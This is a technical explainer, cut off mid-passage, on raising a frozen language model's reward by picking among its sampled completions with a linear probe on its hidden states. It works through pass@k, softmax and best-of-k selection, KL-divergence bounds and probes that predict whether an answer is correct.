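# Maximising a reward with a frozen language model by probing its internal representations

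## Raising a reward without changing the model's weights

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of examples. Given a prompt, it produces a continuation, called a completion. People who use the model for a particular purpose want completions that are useful as well as likely, such as programs that run correctly or replies that the person asking finds helpful. A reward is a number that measures how good a completion is for that purpose. Adapting the model means getting higher-reward completions from it.

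The usual way to raise a language model's reward is to train it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Another way takes less computation and leaves the weights frozen. The model produces several completions of the same prompt, a very small trained function scores each of them, and the user receives one that scores well. The function's input is the vectors of numbers that a language model computes internally when it processes the text, rather than the text itself. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) is the simplest form of this idea and uses a linear function. The approach rests on the hypothesis that pre-training has already supplied most of the ability a task needs, and that adaptation mainly has to extract it.

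### From prompt to completion

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole completion $a$ of a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p_0(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_0(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

A program generates text by drawing one token from the model's distribution, appending it to the prompt, and running the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it meets a stopping condition. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can yield different completions. The frozen model's base distribution is the set of probabilities $p_0(a \mid x)$ it gives to each possible completion $a$ of a prompt $x$.

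The temperature setting controls how varied the samples are; a low temperature concentrates them on the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it involves no randomness. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that this does not always find the most likely completion, because a likely first token can lead to an unlikely continuation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that in open-ended writing, methods that search for high-probability text produce bland passages and repetitive loops. Probability under the base distribution is therefore an imperfect guide to quality, and a different score might work better.

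The raw material for that score comes from inside the model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer, the standard design. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for position $i$ and layer $l$

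$$h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is its value at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

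In such a model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at the last token of a completion can carry information about the whole prompt and completion. Elhage and colleagues note that information added by one layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe can read the stream at an intermediate layer as well as at the end. The hidden state is a fairly small vector, with 4,096 numbers in the seven-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues used.

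### What adaptation tries to maximise

A policy is any rule that gives probabilities to the completions of a prompt. The base distribution is a policy, and so is the frozen model combined with a procedure for choosing among its samples. Li and colleagues state the aim of adaptation as finding a policy $\pi$ with a high expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, a)\,],$$

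where $r(x,a)$ is the reward of completion $a$ for prompt $x$. In words: pick a prompt at random, let the policy produce a completion, note the reward, and average over many repetitions.

Programming is the simplest case. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python tasks. One task asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its three tests require the function to return True for 73 and False for 70 and 23. The reward is 1 if a generated program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. If 30% of a model's samples pass, its expected reward on this prompt is 0.3, and $J$ is the average of these expected rewards over all prompts. Passing three tests does not prove that a program is correct, but Austin and colleagues found that programs that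 passed usually passed further tests too.

Other tasks have no tests to run. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give as a typical request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Few people could put a number on a reply to that, but shown two replies, most could say which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to a reward that nobody observes directly. It sets the probability that a person prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ at

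$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,a_1)}{\exp r(x,a_1) + \exp r(x,a_2)}.$$

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every preference unchanged. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt therefore provide information about which reply is better, but not about which prompts are easy.

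### Fine-tuning, prompting and probing

Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on data for the task, and full fine-tuning updates every weight. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example completions known to be good. These may be written by people, or they may be the model's own completions that received a high reward.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model generates completions, and training changes its weights to make those with higher rewards more likely. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked the model's outputs, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that predicts which output people prefer. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to raise the score that the reward model gave the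 fine-tuned model's outputs. This last step usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model near its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived a loss over pairs of replies. Minimising it raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference.

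*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It keeps each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the adapted matrix is $W_0 + BA$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the stored result of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA is still fine-tuning, because the adapted model computes with different weights and training has to send gradients (which indicate how to change each weight) back through the whole network.

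Prompting changes only the model's input. The user writes instructions or, in few-shot prompting, puts several solved examples before the new problem. Prompting needs no training, but the examples take up space in the prompt, and results can depend on their wording and order.

A probe is a small function that predicts some property from a frozen model's hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced such probes to study what the layers of a network contain, and most later work has used them for the same purpose. *LPASS* (2025) gives the example of a probe that predicts how many lines a piece of code has. If a linear probe is trained to predict the reward instead, it can rank completions using a few thousand coefficients.

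These routes differ in how much of the model a user must be able to reach.

| Route | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including DPO and LoRA | The weights, or additions to them | Weights and gradients |
| Prompting | The input text | Text in, text out |
| Choosing among samples with a probe | Nothing in the model | Sampled completions and their hidden states |

Welleck and colleagues distinguish methods that intervene at each token, which usually need the model's logits or probabilities, from methods that call the model as a black box and process its outputs. Selection with a probe works on whole completions, like the black-box methods, but it also needs the hidden states, which a commercial provider may not supply. GPT-3.5's interface returned no hidden states, so Li and colleagues ran its completions through an open model, Code Llama, and used that model's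 hidden states in their experiments.

### When the reward is available

Every method that learns from rewards needs feedback, but the amount varies. With online feedback, the learner can submit any completion of a training prompt and receive its reward. This is realistic when the training problems come with unit tests or a person is available to judge completions. With offline feedback, the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot get feedback on other completions. Each record contains a prompt and either one completion with its reward or two completions with a label for the better one. Li and colleagues use offline feedback by default.

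In both settings, feedback is available only for the training prompts. Other methods also use the reward on the problem they are solving. Li and colleagues cite Reflexion and LATS, which use feedback from the environment at test time. They exclude such methods from comparison because a learned score adds little when the reward itself is available. For example, someone who has the tests for a new coding problem can run every sampled program and keep one that passes. Using tests this way is legitimate, and many programmers have them, but they aren't always available. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the ordinary example of an autocomplete tool, which has to show the user a single suggestion without unit tests for the code the user is about to write.

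### Counting successes

For tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, the basic measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled completion is correct, averaged over problems. This equals $J$ for the policy that draws the sample. A greedy score is the share of problems that the greedy completion solves. Greedy decoding is a different policy from sampling, so the two scores can differ for the same model.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled completions is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ samples per problem and counting gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ that pass, and compute

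$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\,\right].$$

The fraction is the proportion of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass, so pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.948. The shortcut $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$ gives 0.944, which is close here, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code, still uses their formula to report its results.

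Pass@k is also the score of an oracle that has access to the tests and picks a correct completion whenever one of the $k$ is correct, so no selector working on the same samples can do better. Codex, the code model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their benchmark problems with one sample per problem, while 100 samples per problem included a correct solution for 70.2%. The gap between two such figures is the most that selection can gain over drawing a single sample. Its size depends on the model and on how the samples are drawn. Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures work better for larger $k$, since more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one.

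### Q-Probe

Li and colleagues at Harvard University presented Q-Probe at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 as a compromise between fine-tuning and prompting. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a Q-function gives the expected reward of taking an action in a given state; here the prompt is the state and the whole completion is the action. To answer a prompt, the method draws $k$ completions from the frozen model and stores a hidden state for each pair of prompt and completion. A linear probe turns each hidden state into a score $Q(x,a)$. The method then picks one completion at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(x,a)/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is small, it is almost certain to pick the highest-scoring completion. Only the probe needs training, either to predict the reward or to raise the expected reward of the selected completion. Li and colleagues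 also prove that, as $k$ grows, the procedure approaches the policy with the best trade-off between a high probe score and a small KL divergence from the base distribution.

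## Choosing among samples with a learned score

The limit that Li and colleagues proved for the Q-probe's selection rule applies to very large numbers of samples. With a few dozen samples, the result can be quite different, and the rule can't select an answer that the model didn't sample, however good the score is.

### The selection rule

For a prompt $x$ and a positive number $\beta$, give each completion $a$ the weight $w(a)=\exp(Q(x,a)/\beta)$. Once the frozen model has drawn $a_1,\dots,a_k$ independently from the base distribution, the procedure returns $a_i$ with probability

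$$\frac{w(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w(a_j)}.$$

This is the softmax from next-token prediction, applied to $k$ whole completions instead of the vocabulary. $\beta$ sets how closely the choice follows the score. A completion that scores $\beta$ higher than another is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to be chosen. In their programming experiments, Li and colleagues used $k=48$ and $\beta=0.1$, so a completion that scored 0.3 higher than another was about 20 times as likely to be chosen. In their experiments on human preferences, they set $\beta$ to 0, which always selects the highest-scoring completion. The sampling temperature is a separate setting that affects what the model writes.

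Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. The rule therefore depends only on score differences between completions of the same prompt, and some training losses for the probe suit this better than others. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The base distribution enters the procedure through how often each completion appears among the samples. If the model is twice as likely to write one completion as another, that completion appears twice as often on average, and each copy has its own chance of being picked in the final draw. Because the procedure never computes a base probability, it works even when a provider hides the model's probabilities.

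### What the rule approaches as k grows

Write $\pi_k(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the procedure returns $a$, and $Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)}[w(b)]$ for the average weight of the base model's completions. The theorem of Li and colleagues is that, as $k$ goes to infinity,

$$\pi_k(a \mid x)\;\longrightarrow\;\pi^*(a \mid x)=\frac{p_0(a \mid x)\,\exp(Q(x,a)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

To prove it, fix a completion $a$ and suppose first that the model has already drawn its $k$ samples. The chance of returning $a$ is the combined share of all its copies. Dividing the top and bottom by $k$ gives

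$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{a_i=a\}\,w(a)}{\sum_j w(a_j)} \;=\; w(a)\,\frac{\tfrac1k\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{a_i=a\}}{\tfrac1k\sum_j w(a_j)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{a_i=a\}$ is 1 if sample $i$ is $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Both fractions on the right are now averages over independent draws, so each tends to its expected value by the law of large numbers. The upper one is the proportion of samples equal to $a$, so it tends to $p_0(a \mid x)$. The lower one is the average weight, so it tends to $Z(x)$. This limit is positive because every weight is positive, and finite because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many completions. The whole expression therefore tends to $p_0(a\mid x)\,w(a)/Z(x)$.

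$\pi_k(a\mid x)$ is the average of this expression over all the sets of samples the model might have drawn, so the last step is to move the limit inside the average. This is not always valid, but the bounded convergence theorem allows it here because the expression is a probability and so stays between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues take this step without comment.

### Why the limit is the best policy for the score

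The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the base distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p_0(a\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the usual reason for keeping it small, which is that a policy close to the base model largely keeps the base model's abilities.

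Now consider the aim of scoring high while paying a price of $\beta$ for every nat of divergence:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0).$$

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives $Q(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{p_0(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this for $Q$ in the objective produces

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

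The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second can only lower the objective, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy for this objective, and it achieves a value of $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a policy of the same form, with a reward model's score in place of $Q$. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues point out in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) that this policy's normalising constant is hard to estimate, because it sums over every possible completion. Softmax selection avoids the problem by dividing by the sum of the weights of the $k$ sampled completions.

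$\pi^*$ maximises a quantity that includes the probe's score but not the true reward. Li and colleagues state that $Q$ can be any real-valued function. If the probe had learned to score programs by their length, the theorem would still hold, and the procedure would approach the best trade-off between writing long programs and staying near the base model. Whether a higher score means a higher reward depends on the probe and its training.

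### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible completions, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probe gives them scores 0, 0.5 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$ the weights are $e^0=1$, $e^1\approx2.718$ and $e^2\approx7.389$, so

$$Z=0.7\times1+0.2\times2.718+0.1\times7.389\approx1.983.$$

Multiplying each base probability by its weight and dividing by $Z$ gives the limiting policy, which assigns probability 0.353 to A, 0.274 to B and 0.373 to C. The expected score rises from 0.2 under the base distribution to 0.510 under this policy, whose KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.335 nats. The objective is $0.510-0.5\times0.335\approx0.342$, which matches $\beta\log Z$.

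If A were the only correct answer, the probe would rank the answers backwards. The base model would be right 70% of the time and the limiting policy about 35%, even though that policy is optimal for the score.

For $k=2$ the probabilities follow from listing the possible pairs. The procedure returns C if both samples are C, or if one is C and the softmax picks it over the other:

$$\pi_2(\mathrm{C})=0.1^2+2(0.1)(0.7)\frac{7.389}{7.389+1}+2(0.1)(0.2)\frac{7.389}{7.389+2.718}\approx0.163.$$

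The same calculation gives 0.582 for A and 0.255 for B. The table adds two larger values of $k$.

| Samples $k$ | A | B | C | Expected score | Chance that C is among the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.582 | 0.255 | 0.163 | 0.290 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.407 | 0.285 | 0.308 | 0.450 | 0.651 |
| 48 | 0.364 | 0.277 | 0.359 | 0.497 | 0.994 |
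| Limit | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 0.510 | 1 |

The last column explains most of the gap at $k=2$. The limiting policy returns C 37% of the time, but two draws include C only 19% of the time, so no rule for choosing between them could match that rate. In 49% of cases both samples are A and the scores make no difference. With 48 samples, C is almost always available and the procedure comes close to its limit.

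### How many samples are enough

*Q-Probe* proves the limit but gives no rate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same selection rule under another name and bounds the distance that remains at finite $k$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k)\;\le\;\log\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{k}\right),$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the weight $w(a)$ under the base distribution, divided by its mean. The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$. Uneven weights make the bound worse, because the result then hangs on a few rare, heavily weighted completions that a small batch may miss. In the example $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is 0.943. The bound is 0.386 nats at $k=2$, where the true distance is 0.152, and it falls to 0.019 at $k=48$.

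The paper also shows that, for scores between 0 and 1, the procedure's expected score with $k$ samples falls short of the limiting policy's by a fraction of at most $m/(m+k)$, where $m=e^{1/\beta}/Z-1$. In the example, $m$ is 2.73, so the bound at ten samples is 21%, while the actual shortfall is about 12%.

These guarantees weaken quickly as $\beta$ falls. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\beta)$, where $\sinh$ is the hyperbolic sine. This limit is 1.4 at $\beta=0.5$ but about 5,500 at $\beta=0.1$. The programming experiments used 48 samples and $\beta=0.1$, which gives a worst-case bound of 4.8 nats, too loose to establish that the policy is close to its limit. Guaranteeing 0.1 nats would take more than 50,000 samples at $\beta=0.1$, or a $\beta$ of about 0.33 with 48 samples. A probe whose scores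 are close together would have a tighter guarantee. Still, the limit theorem is more useful as a justification for the rule than as a description of the policy used in those experiments.

Importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to imitate another, offers another way to estimate the number of samples needed. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that, under broad conditions, this number grows like $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the draws. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) describes $e^D$ as a cutoff, with reliable estimates once the sample size is well above it. The target in the example lies 0.335 nats from the base distribution, and $e^{0.335}$ is only about 1.4, so even a few samples are useful.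 For a target 10 nats away, $e^D$ is about 22,000.

How far the procedure moves from the base model is a separate matter from how near it comes to its limit. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if the scores lie between 0 and $R$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,p_0)\;\le\;\log\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,e^{-R/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $R/\beta$ and at most $\log k$. If probe scores ran from 0 to 1 in the programming experiments, $R/\beta$ would be 10 nats, while $\log 48$ is 3.87, so at those settings the number of samples does much more than $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the base model. A linear probe's scores have no fixed range, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* bounds the same divergence without assuming one.

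### Rejection sampling

An older method samples exactly from $\pi^*$. It draws a completion $a$ from the base model, accepts it with probability $w(a)/M$, and otherwise discards it and draws again. Here $M$ is any number at least as large as every possible weight $w(a)$.

In each round, the chance of drawing $a$ and accepting it is $p_0(a\mid x)\,w(a)/M$. Summing this over all completions gives the chance of accepting anything, $Z/M$. Dividing the first chance by the second gives $p_0(a\mid x)\,w(a)/Z$, which is exactly $\pi^*$. The expected number of rounds is one over the acceptance chance, or $M/Z$. Li and colleagues give it as $M$, which is right only when $Z=1$. In the example, the smallest valid $M$ is 7.39, and the procedure needs 3.73 draws on average.

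On average, rejection sampling gets an exact draw from fewer than four completions, while softmax selection with ten is still visibly short of the limit. But rejection sampling requires the user to know in advance the highest weight any completion could receive, including completions nobody has seen, and a cautious guess that is ten times too high makes it ten times slower. Its running time also varies, and in the example about 4% of prompts would need more than ten draws. Softmax selection always draws $k$ completions and can draw them in parallel, which Li and colleagues name as its advantage. They describe it as an approximation to rejection sampling with $k$ in place of $M$.

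They also observe that letting $\beta$ go to 0 requires $M$, and implicitly $k$, to go to infinity. With the smallest valid $M$, however, the expected number of draws in rejection sampling does not grow without limit, because $Z$ grows along with $M$. It levels off at one over the base probability of the top-scoring completion, which is 10 draws in the example. For a long text this number can be enormous, because the model will almost never write the highest-scoring of all possible texts.

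### Best-of-k

As $\beta$ shrinks with $k$ fixed, the softmax puts nearly all its probability on the highest score, and the rule becomes best-of-$k$. Beirami and colleagues give its exact probabilities when no two completions have the same score. Let $F(a)$ be the chance that one base sample scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of $k$ samples scores no higher than $a$ only if all $k$ of them do, so best-of-$k$ returns $a$ with probability

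$$F(a)^k-F^-(a)^k.$$

For two samples in the example this gives 0.49 for A, $0.9^2-0.7^2=0.32$ for B and 0.19 for C.

Best-of-$k$ uses only the order of the scores. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that best-of-$k$ and KL-penalised reinforcement learning both reweight the base model's distribution in favour of higher rewards. When each completion is so improbable that the distribution is effectively continuous, best-of-$k$ multiplies the base probability of $a$ by $kF(a)^{k-1}$, which depends on the completion's rank. The corresponding factor in $\pi^*$, $\exp(Q/\beta)/Z$, depends on the size of the score.

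The rank formula leads to a well-known expression for the divergence. Replace each completion by its rank $u$, the proportion of base samples that score below it. In the continuous case $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, and the highest of $k$ ranks has density $ku^{k-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 ku^{k-1}\log(ku^{k-1})\,du=\log k+(k-1)\left(-\frac1k\right)=\log k-\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

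Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression, which many papers have used as the exact divergence of best-of-$k$, is an upper bound. Completions are discrete, so each one covers an interval of ranks, and merging the ranks in an interval into a single outcome can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be very large. The paper's simplest example has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-$k$ returns the better one with probability $1-2^{-k}$, so its divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, but the formula keeps growing with $k$. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same completion twice. If no completion has probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2k(k-1)\delta$. For 48 samples, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if every completion has probability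 under about 1 in 45,000. That condition is plausible for a long reply but false for a one-word answer.

At $k=48$ the bound is $\log 48-47/48\approx2.89$ nats. In the three-completion example, the actual distance between best-of-48 and the base distribution is about 2.26 nats. The bound grows slowly, by less than 0.7 nats each time the number of samples doubles. It holds whatever the score measures, because best-of-$k$ uses only the ranking of the samples, so even a badly trained probe cannot move best-of-48 more than 2.89 nats from the base model.

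Beirami and colleagues prove a similar limit on the win rate, the chance that the selected completion outscores a fresh sample from the base model. The win rate is at most $k/(k+1)$, because when there are no ties, the $k$ candidates and the fresh sample are all equally likely to score highest. This limit is 50% for best-of-1 and about 98% for best-of-48.

Neither rule always does better on the objective that softmax selection targets, which is the score minus $\beta$ times divergence. With two samples in the example, softmax selection reaches 0.273 and best-of-2 reaches 0.301. Choosing between two samples cannot move the policy far, so always taking the higher-scoring one adds little divergence. With ten samples, softmax selection reaches 0.337, close to the maximum of 0.342, while best-of-10 drops to 0.171 because it has moved 1.28 nats from the base distribution. A user who cares only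 about the score would always choose best-of-$k$. There is more reason to use softmax selection when the score contains errors.

### What no selector can return

Every method here returns one of the completions that the model has already written, so pass@$k$ limits them all. For a single prompt, this sampling ceiling is the chance that $k$ samples contain at least one good completion. If the good completions have total probability $p$ under the base distribution, that chance is

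$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is small, the ceiling is roughly $kp$. If the model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, 48 samples include at least one 4.7% of the time, and an even chance requires 693 samples. When $p$ is zero, no number of samples helps. The same restriction applies in the limit theorem, because $\pi^*$ multiplies each base probability by a finite factor, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

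The relevant base distribution is the one the sampler draws from. Li and colleagues sampled programs at temperature 0.8 with top-p set to 0.95. At each step, top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. A completion that needs a discarded token therefore has probability zero, even if the unmodified model would occasionally write it.

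Aminian and colleagues express the ceiling in terms of coverage, which in its simplest form is one divided by the total probability that the base model assigns to the top-scoring completions. When the score has no errors, their bound on how far best-of-$k$ falls short of the best possible policy depends on coverage divided by $k$, so it becomes small only once $k$ is well above the coverage. This makes the hypothesis that pre-training has already supplied the ability a task needs more precise. For selection to work well, the base model must already produce good completions at a rate not much below one in $k$.

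Fine-tuning does not have this fixed limit, because it changes the base distribution and can make a rare completion common. Kanai and colleagues make the related criticism that best-of-$k$ does not actively search for better responses. Their method searches by altering the model's internal vectors during generation.

Choosing among samples helps less as completions get longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a simplified case in which a completion has $m$ independent tokens and its reward is the average of $m$ token rewards between 0 and 1. When $m$ is large, this average is usually close to its expected value, so the samples differ little in quality. With 100 tokens, the best of 48 samples has at most a 1.6% chance of beating the expected reward by 0.2. With 400 tokens, the same limit applies to a gain of 0.1. The number of samples needed for a given gain grows exponentially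 with length.

Tokens in real text are not independent and real rewards are rarely simple averages, as the paper says. One wrong line can make a program fail, so whole samples can differ sharply in reward. But the calculation shows how much could be gained by selecting earlier. If each token earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, choosing the best of four candidates at every position raises the expected average from 0.5 to 0.94, however long the text is. This requires scoring every candidate token instead of only each finished completion.

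## What hidden states reveal about the quality of an answer

A Q-probe can raise the reward only if the hidden states contain information about a completion's quality that the model's own sampling does not already use, and only if a function as simple as a weighted sum can extract it. The information also has to distinguish between completions of the same prompt, because a score that only separates hard prompts from easy ones gives all $k$ candidates the same value, so the choice among them is random.

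### Generating and judging

Li and colleagues trace the idea behind Q-Probe to a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues, who found that language models are usually better at telling good answers from bad ones than at producing good ones. Selecting answers with a probe uses the model's ability to judge answers to make up for its weaker ability to produce them.

Also in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models assess their own answers. In their P(True) method, they show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. According to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), these self-assessments were fairly well calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 70% of the answers rated 70% likely to be true are true.

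P(True) needs only the model's output, and its performance varies widely. Li and colleagues tried something similar with the seven-billion-parameter Code Llama, prompting it to judge 48 of its own programs for each MBPP problem and returning the one it rated highest. The returned programs passed the tests 31% of the time, barely more than the 29% for a single random sample. A linear probe on the same model's hidden states raised the pass rate to 46%. So hidden states can support better judgements than the model gives when prompted.

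### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Orgad and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of whether hidden states contain this information. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions from ten data sets, using greedy decoding. For each response, a linear probe predicted from one hidden state whether the answer was correct. The probe's performance was measured by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

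It mattered a lot which token the hidden state came from. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only the tokens of "Hartford" determine whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call these the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them. The table gives the AUC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (Winobias) and short arithmetic word problems (Math).

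| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest logit among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on this finding and focuses on the same tokens. A program has no such short span of tokens, so a probe for code has to read some other position.

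The third row of the table is a warning about AUC. At the end of the question the model has not yet written anything, so the probe cannot be judging the answer, and still it predicts correctness about as well as a probe at the end of the response. It must be picking up how likely the model is to get that question right. AUC rewards this. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A score of 1 for every answer to an easy question and 0 for every answer to a hard one has an AUC of

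$$0.9\times0.9+\tfrac12\,(0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9)=0.90,$$

counting ties as half. That score is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues used one greedy answer per question in this experiment, so every pair behind their AUC figures compares answers to different questions. The figures show that information about correctness is present, but they do not show that it can rank candidates.

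### How simple the probe can be

A linear probe works if correct and incorrect answers tend to lie on different sides of a flat boundary in the space of hidden states. Such boundaries seem to be common. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer and often reach several intermediate answers. They split each chain into chunks with one intermediate answer each, had another language model label the answers as right or wrong, and trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the last-layer hidden state at the end of each chunk. They tried several network sizes, including a linear probe, and kept the smallest of the ten probes with the best validation accuracy. In many cases that was the linear one.

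For a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, these probes reached an AUC of 0.82 on school-level word problems (GSM8K), 0.84 on competition problems (MATH) and 0.67 on logic puzzles (KnowLogic). They were also well calibrated. The average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of correct answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across six models and four data sets. Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from a model of the same size that had no training in long reasoning, and they suggest that such training strengthens the signal.

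More complex probes have not helped much. Li and colleagues trained probes on up to 200,336 human comparisons between replies and found that networks with two or three layers did worse than the linear probe, which they attribute to overfitting. The linear probe stopped improving after a fifth of the data.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested ranking directly. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$. A scoring function $S$ then earns

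$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\{S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\},$$

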